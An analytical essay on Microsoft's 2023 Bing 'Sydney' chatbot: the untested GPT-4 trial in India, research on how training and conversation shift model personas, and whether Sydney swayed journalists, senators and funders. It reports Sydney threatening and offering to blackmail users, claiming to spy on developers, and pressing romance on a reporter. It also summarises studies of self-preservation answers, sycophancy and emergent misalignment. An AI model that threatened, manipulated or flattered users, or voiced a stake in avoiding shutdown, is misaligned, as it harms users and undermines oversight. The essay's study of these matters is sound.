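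Later reporting focused instead on whether anyone had approved a 2022 trial of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft said in October 2023 that its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI reviewed the most advanced models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey about the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors. Hagey also found that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

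In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revisited the trial in a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, they found that OpenAI had advised against the trial and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, learned of it informally after a board meeting. Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the trial at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against it, since someone there must at least have known that Microsoft was considering it.

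Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave a similar account in court. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

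Several accounts agree that the companies bypassed their own review. This is evidence about how they made decisions, but only weak evidence about why Sydney behaved as it did. It would help to know which model Gupta was using, which Microsoft could reveal. If it was the early GPT-4, the hostility was already present in that model months before the rush to launch. If it was an older model, a more likely cause is something the two versions shared, such as the training dialogues or the prompt.

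### A test of what larger models say they want

By the time Bing Chat appeared, researchers had already done some laboratory work on how a model's size and training affect the character it presents. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer, Lukošiūtė and colleagues (2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, and gave them to models from the AI company Anthropic that varied in size and amount of RLHF. One set asked in various ways whether the model would accept being shut down. Larger models were more likely to choose answers that expressed a wish to preserve themselves or their goals, and more likely to repeat the user's opinions back, a habit known as sycophancy.

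Branwen used this to explain why Sydney reacted so strongly to people who had leaked its rules. Without RLHF, the largest models in the study chose the self-preserving answer about 60 per cent of the time, while the small ones chose it about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. GPT-4 was presumably much larger, so it might show the tendency more strongly.

There are good reasons to doubt that the study applies to Sydney. The models answered multiple-choice questions in the role of an assistant, and one critic pointed out that this measured the character rather than a fixed property of large models. Branwen fairly replied that Sydney was also supposed to be an assistant, but choosing between two answers is still very different from making a threat in a live conversation. From the study's results on sycophancy, one would also expect a large model to agree with its users, but Sydney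 insisted to several of them that they had the year wrong. Someone who repeated the sycophancy test on OpenAI's models found sycophancy in some that had received further training, but in none that had only learned to predict text. This would fit Branwen's view that Sydney had received little RLHF, but only if one sets aside the Anthropic result.

The findings on RLHF also count against his use of the study. Models with more RLHF expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. If Microsoft had skipped RLHF, this result suggests Sydney should have expressed a weaker one.

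### How narrow training changes a persona

Better experiments came later. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through the usual assistant training, on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained no threats or opinions about humanity. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

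Two comparisons helped to show the cause. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change, and it also mattered what sort of character would write it for an unsuspecting user.

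This means Sydney could have made threats even if Microsoft never trained it on any. Some feature of the sample dialogues might have suggested a touchy or manipulative character, and the model could have extended that character to situations the dialogues never covered. The experiment also weakens the link between bad behaviour and missing RLHF, because GPT-4o had been through RLHF and a small amount of further training still changed it. Microsoft could have received a well-behaved model from OpenAI and made it behave badly through further training. But nobody outside the companies knows what the training dialogues contained, so the experiment shows only that Sydney's behaviour could have arisen this way.

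Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for the source of such changes in *Persona Vectors*. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers instructed a model to behave in, say, an evil way, and then instructed it to avoid doing so, and recorded its activations while it answered the same questions. They subtracted one average from the other:

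persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result is a vector, which is a direction in the model's activations. The further the activations lie along it, the more the answers tend to show the trait. Adding the vector to the activations made the models' answers more evil, sycophantic or likely to contain made-up information, depending on the trait, and subtracting it reduced the trait.

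The researchers worked with two small open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They varied the system prompt and the example exchanges before a question, and found that the model's position along the vector before it began to answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83. Further training also moved the models along the same vectors. For instance, training on wrong answers to math problems could make a model score higher for evil.

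Anthropic, which published the research, mentioned Sydney as an example of the kind of change it wanted to prevent. The research suggests that explanations based on training and those based on the prompt or conversation may describe different ways of moving a model in the same internal direction. With access to the original Bing model, researchers could have measured how far each of Roose's messages moved it in that direction, but this would not have shown whether the model wanted anything, because the direction for a trait is defined by how the model writes.

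### How a conversation changes a persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Roose's situation. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the models' activations. The activations varied most along a line with the models' normal helpful assistant near one end and more fantastical or mystical characters towards the other. The researchers then had another language model play the user in long conversations of different kinds, and tracked where the models fell along this line.

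In conversations about programming, the models stayed near the assistant end. They drifted away from it when the simulated user was emotionally vulnerable, as in a conversation with a therapist, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one case, a model gradually presented itself as a distressed user's romantic companion. The user's latest message predicted well where the model's next reply would fall. When the researchers stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, harmful replies to prompts designed to draw out a bad persona fell by roughly half, and the models scored about as well as before on tests of ability.

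Roose's conversation fits this pattern well. He asked the chatbot about its feelings, its rules and its hidden self, and offered it friendship. When he asked for help buying a rake, it immediately went back to acting as an ordinary search assistant. The result also suggests that a conversation's subject matters more than its length, which would correct Microsoft's account. Length may still matter in another way. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu, Bashkansky and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots could drift noticeably from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation, and linked this to a decline in the model's attention to the prompt as the text grew.

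Neither study accounts for everything in the February transcripts. A dispute over a film's release date turned nasty quickly, though it wasn't a conversation about the chatbot's nature. The models in the studies were also different from Sydney, and most had received more thorough assistant training than Branwen believes Sydney had.

Outsiders cannot test the possible causes on the original model. Microsoft has not released it for study, and in August 2024 the company removed the setting through which users could apparently still reach it. With access, researchers could replay the February conversations and change one thing at a time, for example by replacing the prompt, removing the search results or correcting the speaker labels. They could then run each version many times and count the hostile replies. Unless Microsoft runs these tests and publishes the results, outsiders can say only which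 causes could have produced behaviour like Sydney's.

### Why later Sydneys are not new evidence

Users have reported characters like Sydney in several later models. In February 2024, Bing Chat, by then renamed Copilot, threatened people who gave it prompts designed to bring out such a persona. In August 2024, a Twitter user showed that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without assistant training could write a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice. These may not be cases of the same failure, and they don't necessarily show that language models tend to turn into Sydney when their developers are careless.

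The later models, however, were almost certainly trained on text about Sydney, since the transcripts, news coverage and thousands of online discussions were on the web when companies collected their training data. A model trained on this material can imitate Sydney for the same reason that it can imitate Sherlock Holmes. It would do so whether or not language models tend to develop such a character by themselves, so the imitation is not evidence for either view. Llama's rant makes this especially clear, because a model could not express a grudge against Roose in particular without having been trained on text about him.

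Branwen predicted this in February 2023, when he wrote that Microsoft could change its own model but could not remove the persona from the text other companies would train on. Cases count as independent when the model could not have read about Sydney. Gupta's complaint, if genuine, describes one such case, from an earlier test of the same product. A model trained on text from before 2023, or on later text that does not mention Sydney, would provide a cleaner comparison.

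The imitations may still be evidence of how stories about bad AI affect new models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training as an assistant weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. The published transcripts of Sydney could therefore make similar behaviour somewhat more likely in later models, although the experiment used large numbers of synthetic documents and did not measure the effect of a single famous case.

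## Who cited the episodes, and what they took them to show

People read the February transcripts and used them in arguments before the transcripts became training data for later models. The New York Times put Roose's conversation on its front page. US Senator Michael Bennet (2023) cited three of the cases in a letter to five technology executives, and Stuart Russell quoted one in written evidence to the Senate. These documents are public and dated, so they are a good place to look for signs of whom Sydney persuaded.

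A citation is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years will naturally cite the most famous recent example, and so will someone whom that example converted last week, perhaps in almost the same words. Showing that Sydney changed a person's mind requires knowing what they thought before and, ideally, having their own account of what changed it. Showing that it changed a decision also requires a reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

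### Journalists and columnists

Mollman mentions the front-page story in his Fortune article on the Gupta complaint. The front-page placement shows that the newspaper's editors thought a chatbot's declaration of love was important news for a general audience. OpenAI, by contrast, had announced its boat-racing agent on a company blog. But the placement doesn't show what readers concluded, and people who read the same conversation drew very different lessons from it.

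Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he was glad the discussion was happening in the open, because such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He treated the episode as an argument for releasing chatbots to the public and learning from what happened. Gupta's complaint, if genuine, partly supports him, since it also came from an ordinary user. But Microsoft had almost three months to learn from the complaint before Roose talked to Bing.

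In his first column, Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these chatbots. He now worried more that they would learn to influence people, and might persuade some of them to do harmful things. His account makes it credible that the episode changed his mind, because it gives his earlier view, his later one and a reason for the change.

Ben Thompson's focus shifted in a similar way in Stratechery. He had written about Bing's mistakes the day before his long session with Sydney. Afterwards, he wrote that the entire focus on facts was "missing the point" and called the session the most surprising computer experience of his life. He did not think Sydney was sentient, but for the first time he felt some sympathy for Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google had fired after he publicly claimed that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

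Sydney had an enormous persuasive effect on Thompson, but he is a poor example of someone it persuaded about misalignment. His conclusions were more about business than danger. He thought that people cared more about personality than accuracy, and that some company would eventually sell an unrestricted chatbot like Sydney, which he wanted to use himself. He did repeat a suggestion from a Twitter user called janus that aligning a language model might mean steering it towards the right persona, but said he did not know whether this was true. He also wondered whether people were ready for the technology.

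TIME made the connection with alignment explicit. Its article presented Bing's threats as "a sign of worse to come" and explained to general readers how developers use RLHF to try to make chatbots behave. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot", meaning an event that does little harm itself but is a sign of greater harm to come. His argument ran roughly as follows:

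- Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, so its developers cannot say in advance what it will do.
- Further training puts a friendly mask on the model without changing what is underneath, and an unexpected prompt can make the mask slip.
- Companies are racing to make these systems more capable and connect them to the internet.
- A system of this type will therefore eventually become dangerous to humanity as a whole.

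Bing is a good example of the first step, and perhaps of the second. The last step is a forecast about much more capable systems. Leahy was already running an AI safety company in February 2023, so the article is evidence that he found Sydney useful for persuading others, not that Sydney persuaded him.

Von Hagen, the student whom Bing had called a threat, told TIME that people had long been warning about AI, but that many others assumed those people had read too much science fiction. "Now it's part of a consumer product, more people are noticing," he said. He hoped his own experience would draw attention to alignment. His explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, and because he was at the centre of the story, he was probably hearing from many people who had noticed.

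The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel looks at first like a clear case of conversion. After a night of reading about Sydney, he published an essay arguing that it was time to panic about AI safety. A week later, Hoel, in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, answered common objections to that view and gave more detail about what had surprised him. He had known that language models could behave like this. What he had not expected was for Microsoft to release one that was "so obviously unhinged" and yet so convincing. His surprise was therefore largely about a company's judgement. (He also wrote that Bing had tried to break up Roose's marriage without any prompting, which leaves out the hour of talk about feelings and friendship.)

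The essay does describe a real reversal, but it was caused by what language models could do rather than by Sydney's threats. In 2017, Hoel had argued that a machine with general intelligence was unlikely. He reasoned by analogy from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies, roughly, that no single learning system can be best at every possible task. He therefore expected specialised programs to keep improving while general ones lagged far behind. Then programs trained only to predict text turned out to be good at a huge range of tasks. Hoel wrote that he had been wrong, and gave ChatGPT's breadth of knowledge as an example. Sydney seems to have made the matter feel urgent.

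Hoel also thought that Gary Marcus, who had long criticised claims about AI progress, was becoming more fearful. Sydney may have increased Marcus's concern, but he was already warning that language models could do harm. WIRED had published his article *The Dark Risk of Large Language Models* in December 2022, about six weeks before Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

Alex Petropoulos hoped the episode would get other people to take AI safety seriously. In The American Spectator's *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue*, he wrote that it might become a "Sputnik moment" for the field, which he said had only 400 people working in it worldwide. He separated the two senses of misalignment more carefully than most commentators did, arguing that Bing had behaved in ways its developers did not intend but was incapable of having aims of its own. He thought it was good that a chatbot had failed so publicly,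 because its outrageous messages could draw attention to the problem while doing little real damage.

Petropoulos pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published alignment strategies in the weeks after the outbursts, though he added that their safety teams had already been developing them. He was also confident that Bing "will have inspired people to take AI safety more seriously", but he did not name anyone.

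Other commentators doubted the more dramatic readings. Olson, in *Worse than wrong, Microsoft's 'Sydney' is too convincing*, reported that admiration for Bing had turned to worry in less than a week. She wrote that the chatbot was nowhere near sentient, and that the danger was that people would believe it was. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, found Roose's conversation "less eerie than others" did. In a 26 February column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *The danger of AI is one we're not talking about*, he argued that Roose had wanted something weird and the system had correctly predicted what that would look like. Klein also discussed alignment, but he was more concerned with who would control AI.

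Some critics blamed the coverage. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, suggested that Roose had hoped the chatbot would misbehave. It also quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had told the Washington Post that Bing's humanlike replies reflected the online conversations in its training data. Pirate Wires' *It's a chat bot, Kevin* (2023) complained that the New York Times had printed a 10,000-word conversation without properly explaining what such a system was or how it worked.

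These writers are not a representative sample of journalists. A columnist who read the transcript and was unmoved had little reason to write about it, so strong reactions are overrepresented in print. Still, Sydney changed how at least a few writers thought about chatbots, though often without changing their views on misalignment.

A year later, in February 2024, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that his original column was probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He mentioned nonstop news coverage, references in congressional hearings and a craft beer named Sydney Loves Kevin. He thought the column had changed the course of AI development, because Microsoft had tamed Bing and other companies had removed anything like a strong personality from their chatbots. He had heard that engineers at one company, preparing a coming release,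 had made it their top priority that the chatbot not break up his marriage.

The publicity is beyond dispute, and the effect on companies is plausible because they have an obvious commercial reason to avoid a similar front page. But Roose is not a neutral judge of his own importance, and the timing only partly supports him. Microsoft introduced its five-turn limit the day after his column appeared, but it had publicly discussed the problem with long chats the day before the column. The column may have hastened the limit, but it did not alert Microsoft to the problem. A company might also tame a chatbot's personality to protect its reputation, without having changed its mind about AI risk.

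### Senator Bennet's letter

Bennet wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Google, Microsoft and Meta about chatbots and children on 21 March 2023, just under five weeks after Roose's column. He thought companies were rushing to put chatbots into products that teenagers used, and his longest examples came from My AI, a chatbot that Snap had just added to Snapchat. When a Washington Post reporter posed as a 15-year-old boy whose parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, My AI suggested ways to move the app to a device they didn't know about. It also gave researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl ideas for lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man.

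Bennet turned to Bing only after these cases, to show that Snap's chatbot was not the only one producing alarming messages. He briefly mentioned its declaration of love to Roose, its claim to have spied on developers through their webcams and its threat to blackmail Seth Lazar. None of the three users was a child, but Bennet argued that replies like these would be worse for young people, who are more impressionable and less able to tell fact from fiction.

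In his footnotes, he cited the New York Times, The Verge and TIME for Bing. For the effect on children, he cited medical and social research, including work on the development of the adolescent brain and a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which found that 57 per cent of teenage girls felt persistently sad or hopeless in 2021. He cited no research on alignment. He took the threat in Lazar's case from the TIME article, which was largely about alignment, but left out the article's argument.

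Bennet's questions to the companies follow the same pattern. He asked about safety features for younger users, checks for harm before release, audits of the underlying models, the data they kept about children, and how many staff worked on safety. An audit could well have caught Sydney's threats, whatever had caused them. But he did not ask whether a chatbot might develop aims of its own, or whether the companies could tell if it did.

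The letter supports part of the common claim about policymakers. Senator Bennet cited news reports of Bing's behaviour in an official letter and did not use the research on specification gaming, which had been available for years. But he took the reports as evidence about unsafe products. Bing probably did not prompt the letter, either. The Snapchat cases had come out on 10 and 14 March, within two weeks of his writing, while the Bing cases were over a month old. He could have removed the sentences about Bing without changing his argument or any of his questions.

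### Stuart Russell's testimony

Russell testified on 25 July 2023 to a Senate subcommittee considering how to regulate AI. Unlike Bennet, he used Sydney to support a claim about language models' aims. He had argued that these models might learn goal-seeking "modes" from the people they imitate, and in his written testimony he called the effect "quite apparent" in Roose's transcript. He wrote that something in the conversation seemed to have activated a "marry me" goal, which Sydney then pursued for page after page.

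He plainly wanted the senators to feel the force of the conversation. He quoted several of the love messages, including their emojis, and added in a footnote that it was impossible to convey how disturbing the exchange was and that readers should look at the original. He wrote that Roose had failed to distract Sydney with subjects such as garden rakes, though the rake request had in fact worked for a while.

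Russell cited far more technical research than Bennet did. Some of it was about how unreliable AI systems can be:

- Changing a few pixels in a picture, too slightly for a person to notice, can make an image-recognition system put it in any category an attacker chooses.
- A company that trains a system for someone else can hide a "backdoor" in it, so that a specially designed input produces whatever output the company wants.
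- Russell's own group had found that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, by playing in a legal but unusual style.

He used other research to show how people might misuse AI. In one study, researchers used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. In an exercise with students at MIT, chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to make them.

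None of these results concerns the aims of language models. For his claim about those aims, Russell offered his argument about imitation and one concrete example, Sydney, relying on a newspaper transcript where a writer would normally cite a research result. He could have cited the experiment by Perez and colleagues on self-preservation, although its multiple-choice answers would also have been weak evidence of aims.

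Russell could also have used the standard examples of specification gaming, such as the boat, the robot hand or the brick, when he warned the senators about systems that pursue a badly chosen objective. Instead he chose the programs that select posts on social media, which he said learn to manipulate people because their designers reward them for clicks. He cited evidence from theory and simulations, because the companies would not let researchers run the large experiments needed to test this. But the senators and their voters used social media every day, and he presumably thought it would interest them more than a simulated robot.

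Russell told the senators that he had worked for a decade on the problem of AI escaping human control, so Sydney did not persuade him that it might happen. If his citation is evidence of any influence, it must be influence on the senators, and the record of the hearing gives some idea of how they reacted.

### What the senators talked about

The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) covers a session of more than two hours, in which no senator or witness mentioned Bing or Sydney. In his opening remarks, Russell repeated the claim from his written testimony that language models probably absorb human goals, but he left out Roose. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony and quoted its passage about the physicist Lord Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine".

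Blumenthal thought dramatic examples had affected the public. He said the word he kept hearing about AI was "scary", and that the science-fiction picture of a machine out of control was what held people's attention. But his own example was a fake recording of his voice reading an introduction written by ChatGPT, which he had played to open an earlier hearing. He said it had deeply frightened many people who heard it. The recording demonstrated impersonation, and the machine had done exactly what its users wanted.

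Research on biological weapons got much more attention at the hearing than Sydney did. Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people make such weapons. The team found that existing models could supply some of the knowledge missing from textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected models to fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years. He said the company had briefed several government officials, all of whom found the results disquieting. Blumenthal later cited the study when he asked whether the law should require companies to employ qualified testers.

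This counts against any general claim that policymakers respond to transcripts and ignore research. But the study was about people misusing AI, so the hearing does not show that research on misalignment could have the same effect. Amodei was well placed to bring up such research, since he was one of the two people who had reported the boat-racing agent in 2016, but he did not mention it aloud.

Much of the rest of the hearing was about election fakes, phone scams, copyright, low-paid workers in Kenya and the supply of computer chips from Taiwan. Several senators compared AI with social media, which they thought Congress had regulated too late. Marsha Blackburn talked about the harm social media had done to children, and Josh Hawley named children among his priorities for AI. Bennet's letter fits this pattern, since politicians who had spent years worrying about children online could add Sydney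 to that concern without taking a view on alignment.

In this hearing, Roose's column came up only in a written statement, which the senators may not have read in full. But this is only one hearing, and Roose says the column came up in others.

### Britain and the European Union

Russell, who had advised the first drafters of the EU's AI Act and spoken to members of the European Parliament, also gave some indication of what moved European legislators. He told the Senate that the EU had needed to create an entirely new section of the law for large language models, because legislators had not been thinking about them when they drafted it. He attributed the change to the technology as a whole and did not connect it with Bing. The dates also suggest that Sydney could not have started it, since the EU's member governments had agreed a position covering general-purpose AI systems in December 2022,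 two months before Bing Chat was launched.

Sydney may have had some influence in Britain through Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the government appointed in June 2023 to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI. In April, he had published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Russell took three facts from it: the computing power behind the largest AI projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012, eight organisations had raised $20 billion for general AI in the first three months of 2023, and a leading researcher had told Hogarth that such a system was "possible from now onwards". All three are reasons to expect more powerful AI soon, but none concerns Sydney. Much better evidence of Sydney's influence would be a dated British or European document in which an official gave it as a reason for a decision.

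### Funders

Funders matter to the common claim because, as Russell told the senators, foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research at the time. If Sydney had persuaded these funders, it could have affected the field directly.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI, was already concerned about those risks before Bing Chat. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, largely because of them. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, reacted cautiously to Bing Chat at the end of February 2023.

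About a week after Roose's column, and a few days before that reaction, Karnofsky announced that he would take leave from Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety. The timing is weak evidence that Sydney influenced him, because he had been writing about the risks of advanced AI for years and a decision of that size usually takes longer than a week.

The claim that Sydney influenced funders more than research did is unproven without evidence such as a grant announcement listing Bing as a reason, or a funder's own account of changing a budget because of it. An increase in spending during 2023 would not be enough, because so much else happened in AI that year.

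### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the rival explanation

Concern about AI rose in 2023, but Sydney was only one possible cause. ChatGPT was already popular when Bing Chat appeared, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Many people may have become worried because AI could suddenly do much more than they had expected.

Two of the most eminent converts gave this reason. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, told the Senate hearing that the "giant leap" made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. Researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he and many others now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. The shorter estimates particularly worried him because they left too little time to deal with the risks.

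Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, gave a similar reason when he left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times, in an interview that Russell quotes, that he had thought such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. By July, according to Russell, Hinton's estimate was 5 to 20 years. Every AI researcher Russell had spoken to in the past year also told him that general AI felt much closer than before.

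Bengio and Hinton had no obvious motive for hiding the influence of a newspaper story, though the reasons they gave may not have been their real or only ones. They had spent their careers on neural networks and knew that a language model could produce a threat or a declaration of love by imitating its training data, so Sydney's messages would probably have surprised them less than its fluency.

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023 supports the same conclusion. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had been released eight days earlier. The signatories based this limit on capability.

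People already concerned about AI risk noticed the change in public attention as it happened. *Widening Overton Window*, a discussion on a forum where many of them wrote, began with a list of recent signs. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme.) The list included the open letter, a TIME essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, and remarks by several members of Congress. It also included a Fox News reporter's question at the White House about what the president was doing to prevent an AI catastrophe. The list did not mention Bing. One commenter feared that everyone would lose interest once "the shock-value of GPT wears off".

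These people had good reason to remember Sydney, so its absence from their list is some evidence against its influence. But the list covered only the previous few days, and Sydney could have contributed earlier by making editors and reporters more willing to cover the subject. One participant in the same discussion reported that Roose and his co-host had just had Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on their podcast and asked him about the open letter and the long-term risks of AI. Roose may have been more willing to ask after his own conversation with Bing, though he may also have asked because the letter was the biggest technology story of the week.

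Capability and Sydney are also hard to treat as rival explanations because Bing Chat was running on an early version of GPT-4. People who met Sydney were seeing a more capable model than ChatGPT, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4. TIME's article described Bing's ability to handle advanced concepts and take in new information as impressive, and said that this power could be dangerous in a system that also threatened people and ignored its restrictions. A much less fluent chatbot could have made the same threats without frightening anyone. Some readers may have learned from Sydney how capable language models had become.

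Later accounts often tell all this as one story. A podcast episode from Longview Investigations, featuring interviews with Roose, Hinton and Bengio, introduces the months after ChatGPT as a time when a technology executive begged for regulation, a chatbot seemed to fall in love and the "godfathers" of AI became frightened. All three happened within a few months. Hearing them together, listeners may think the chatbot helped to frighten the godfathers, but Bengio gave a different reason in his evidence to the Senate.

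Opinion polls cannot separate the causes either. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, two months before Bing Chat, 38 per cent of 11,004 people said they were more concerned. In a survey of 11,201 people that ended in early August 2023, 52 per cent did. The share had barely changed between 2021 and 2022, so a rise of 14 percentage points in under eight months is striking.

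But those months included Bing Chat, GPT-4, the open letter, Hinton's departure from Google and a public statement, signed by all three witnesses at the July hearing, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They also included a lot of news about jobs, cheating in schools and faked images. The question was about AI in daily life, so people could say they were more concerned without thinking of misalignment. A survey that asked the same question in the last week of February 2023, and also asked whether people had heard about Sydney, would have been much more useful. Even then, people who follow technology news would have been more likely to have heard of Sydney, and their views on AI may already have differed from everyone else's.

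## Experiments on why vivid cases persuade

So much happened in AI in 2023 that it is hard to tell from polls and public letters which features of an episode moved people. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving similar people different versions of the same message and comparing their answers. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, mostly with advertisements and health warnings, and many are relevant to the popular idea that Sydney persuaded people because it was vivid.

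### Vividness

In 1980, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people more than pallid, abstract information does. They defined information as vivid if it is likely to hold people's attention and excite their imagination because it is emotionally interesting, easy to picture, and close to them in time, in space or to the senses (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). They expected people to pay more attention to such information, think about it more and remember it better.

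Experiments did not support the idea that vividness makes a message more persuasive very well. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all". In some experiments, vividness made the message less persuasive. Frey and Eagly found in 1993 that people who heard a concretely worded recording of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. They suggested that the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument.

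In *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984), Kisielius and Sternthal proposed that the effect of vivid material depends on whether the information it brings to mind favours the message. This would reconcile the conflicting results. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they used the same idea to explain why vividness so often has no effect. It could also explain why people reacted so differently to Roose's transcript, which might remind one reader of earlier warnings about AI and another of how easily people can get a chatbot to write nonsense.

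In two experiments from 1988, Collins and colleagues found that people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, but that it changed their own attitudes no more than the plain one did. These results give reason to doubt judgements like those of von Hagen and Petropoulos, who both thought Sydney was making other people take AI safety more seriously.

Blondé and Girandola tried to settle the matter by combining 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. In each one, researchers had randomly assigned people to a more vivid or less vivid version of a message and then measured their attitudes, their intentions or both. The standard measure of the difference is:

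d = (average score with vivid message − average score with plain message) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Blondé and Girandola found a d of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that about 62 per cent of people who get the vivid version score above the average for the plain version, compared with 50 per cent if vividness made no difference.

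Even this may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola left out the experiments with extreme results, the effects shrank by almost half, to 0.17 and 0.22. They describe their findings as unchanged because both effects remained statistically significant. The results were also skewed in a way that can happen when journals reject small studies that found no effect. Blondé and Girandola thought this bias unlikely because a formal test for it fell just short of significance.

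The experiments also differed a lot from the Sydney case. Most participants were students, and most messages were about products or health. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as HIV testing, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect from a threatening chatbot. But the effect was larger when people remembered more of the message, and "I want to be alive" is easy to remember, though only eight of the experiments on attitudes measured memory.

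### Stories against statistics

Another group of experiments compares a story about one case with figures about many. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*. They found that stories persuade people more than statistics do when the issue engages their emotions, as when it involves a severe threat, their health or themselves, but that statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild or falls on someone else.

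By this rule, Sydney's effect should depend on what readers thought was at stake. The threat was mild and concerned another person if they saw a search engine pestering a journalist, but extremely severe if they saw an early sign of machines that humanity could not control. Sydney would then have been better at alarming people who were already worried than at converting those who were not, though this inference goes beyond what the experiments measured.

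Personal testimony seems particularly effective. In Blondé and Girandola's analysis, experiments that compared a testimonial with neutral information found larger effects on people's intentions than other experiments. But only five experiments on intentions used testimonials, and Amos and Spears ran three of them. Those three found effects on attitudes of 1.52 with 53 passers-by, 0.96 with 84 students and 0.37 with 220 students. The effect shrank as the sample grew, so 0.37 is probably the best guide.

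Stories are also easier to recall than statistics, according to *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023). In its experiments, the effect of a statistic on beliefs faded by 73 per cent within a day, while the effect of a story faded by 32 per cent. A story that is no more convincing than a statistic at first could therefore have more influence later.

These findings help explain why more people remember Sydney than Perez and colleagues' study of self-preservation, which reported its results as percentages. They explain less well why more people remember Sydney than the boat, which is also a story about one case.

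### Small accidents in unfamiliar systems

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some accidents cause far more alarm than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he argued that people react partly to what an accident seems to reveal about the future, which he called its signal potential. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if the public takes it as a sign of disasters to come. One of his examples was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and higher costs for the whole nuclear industry.

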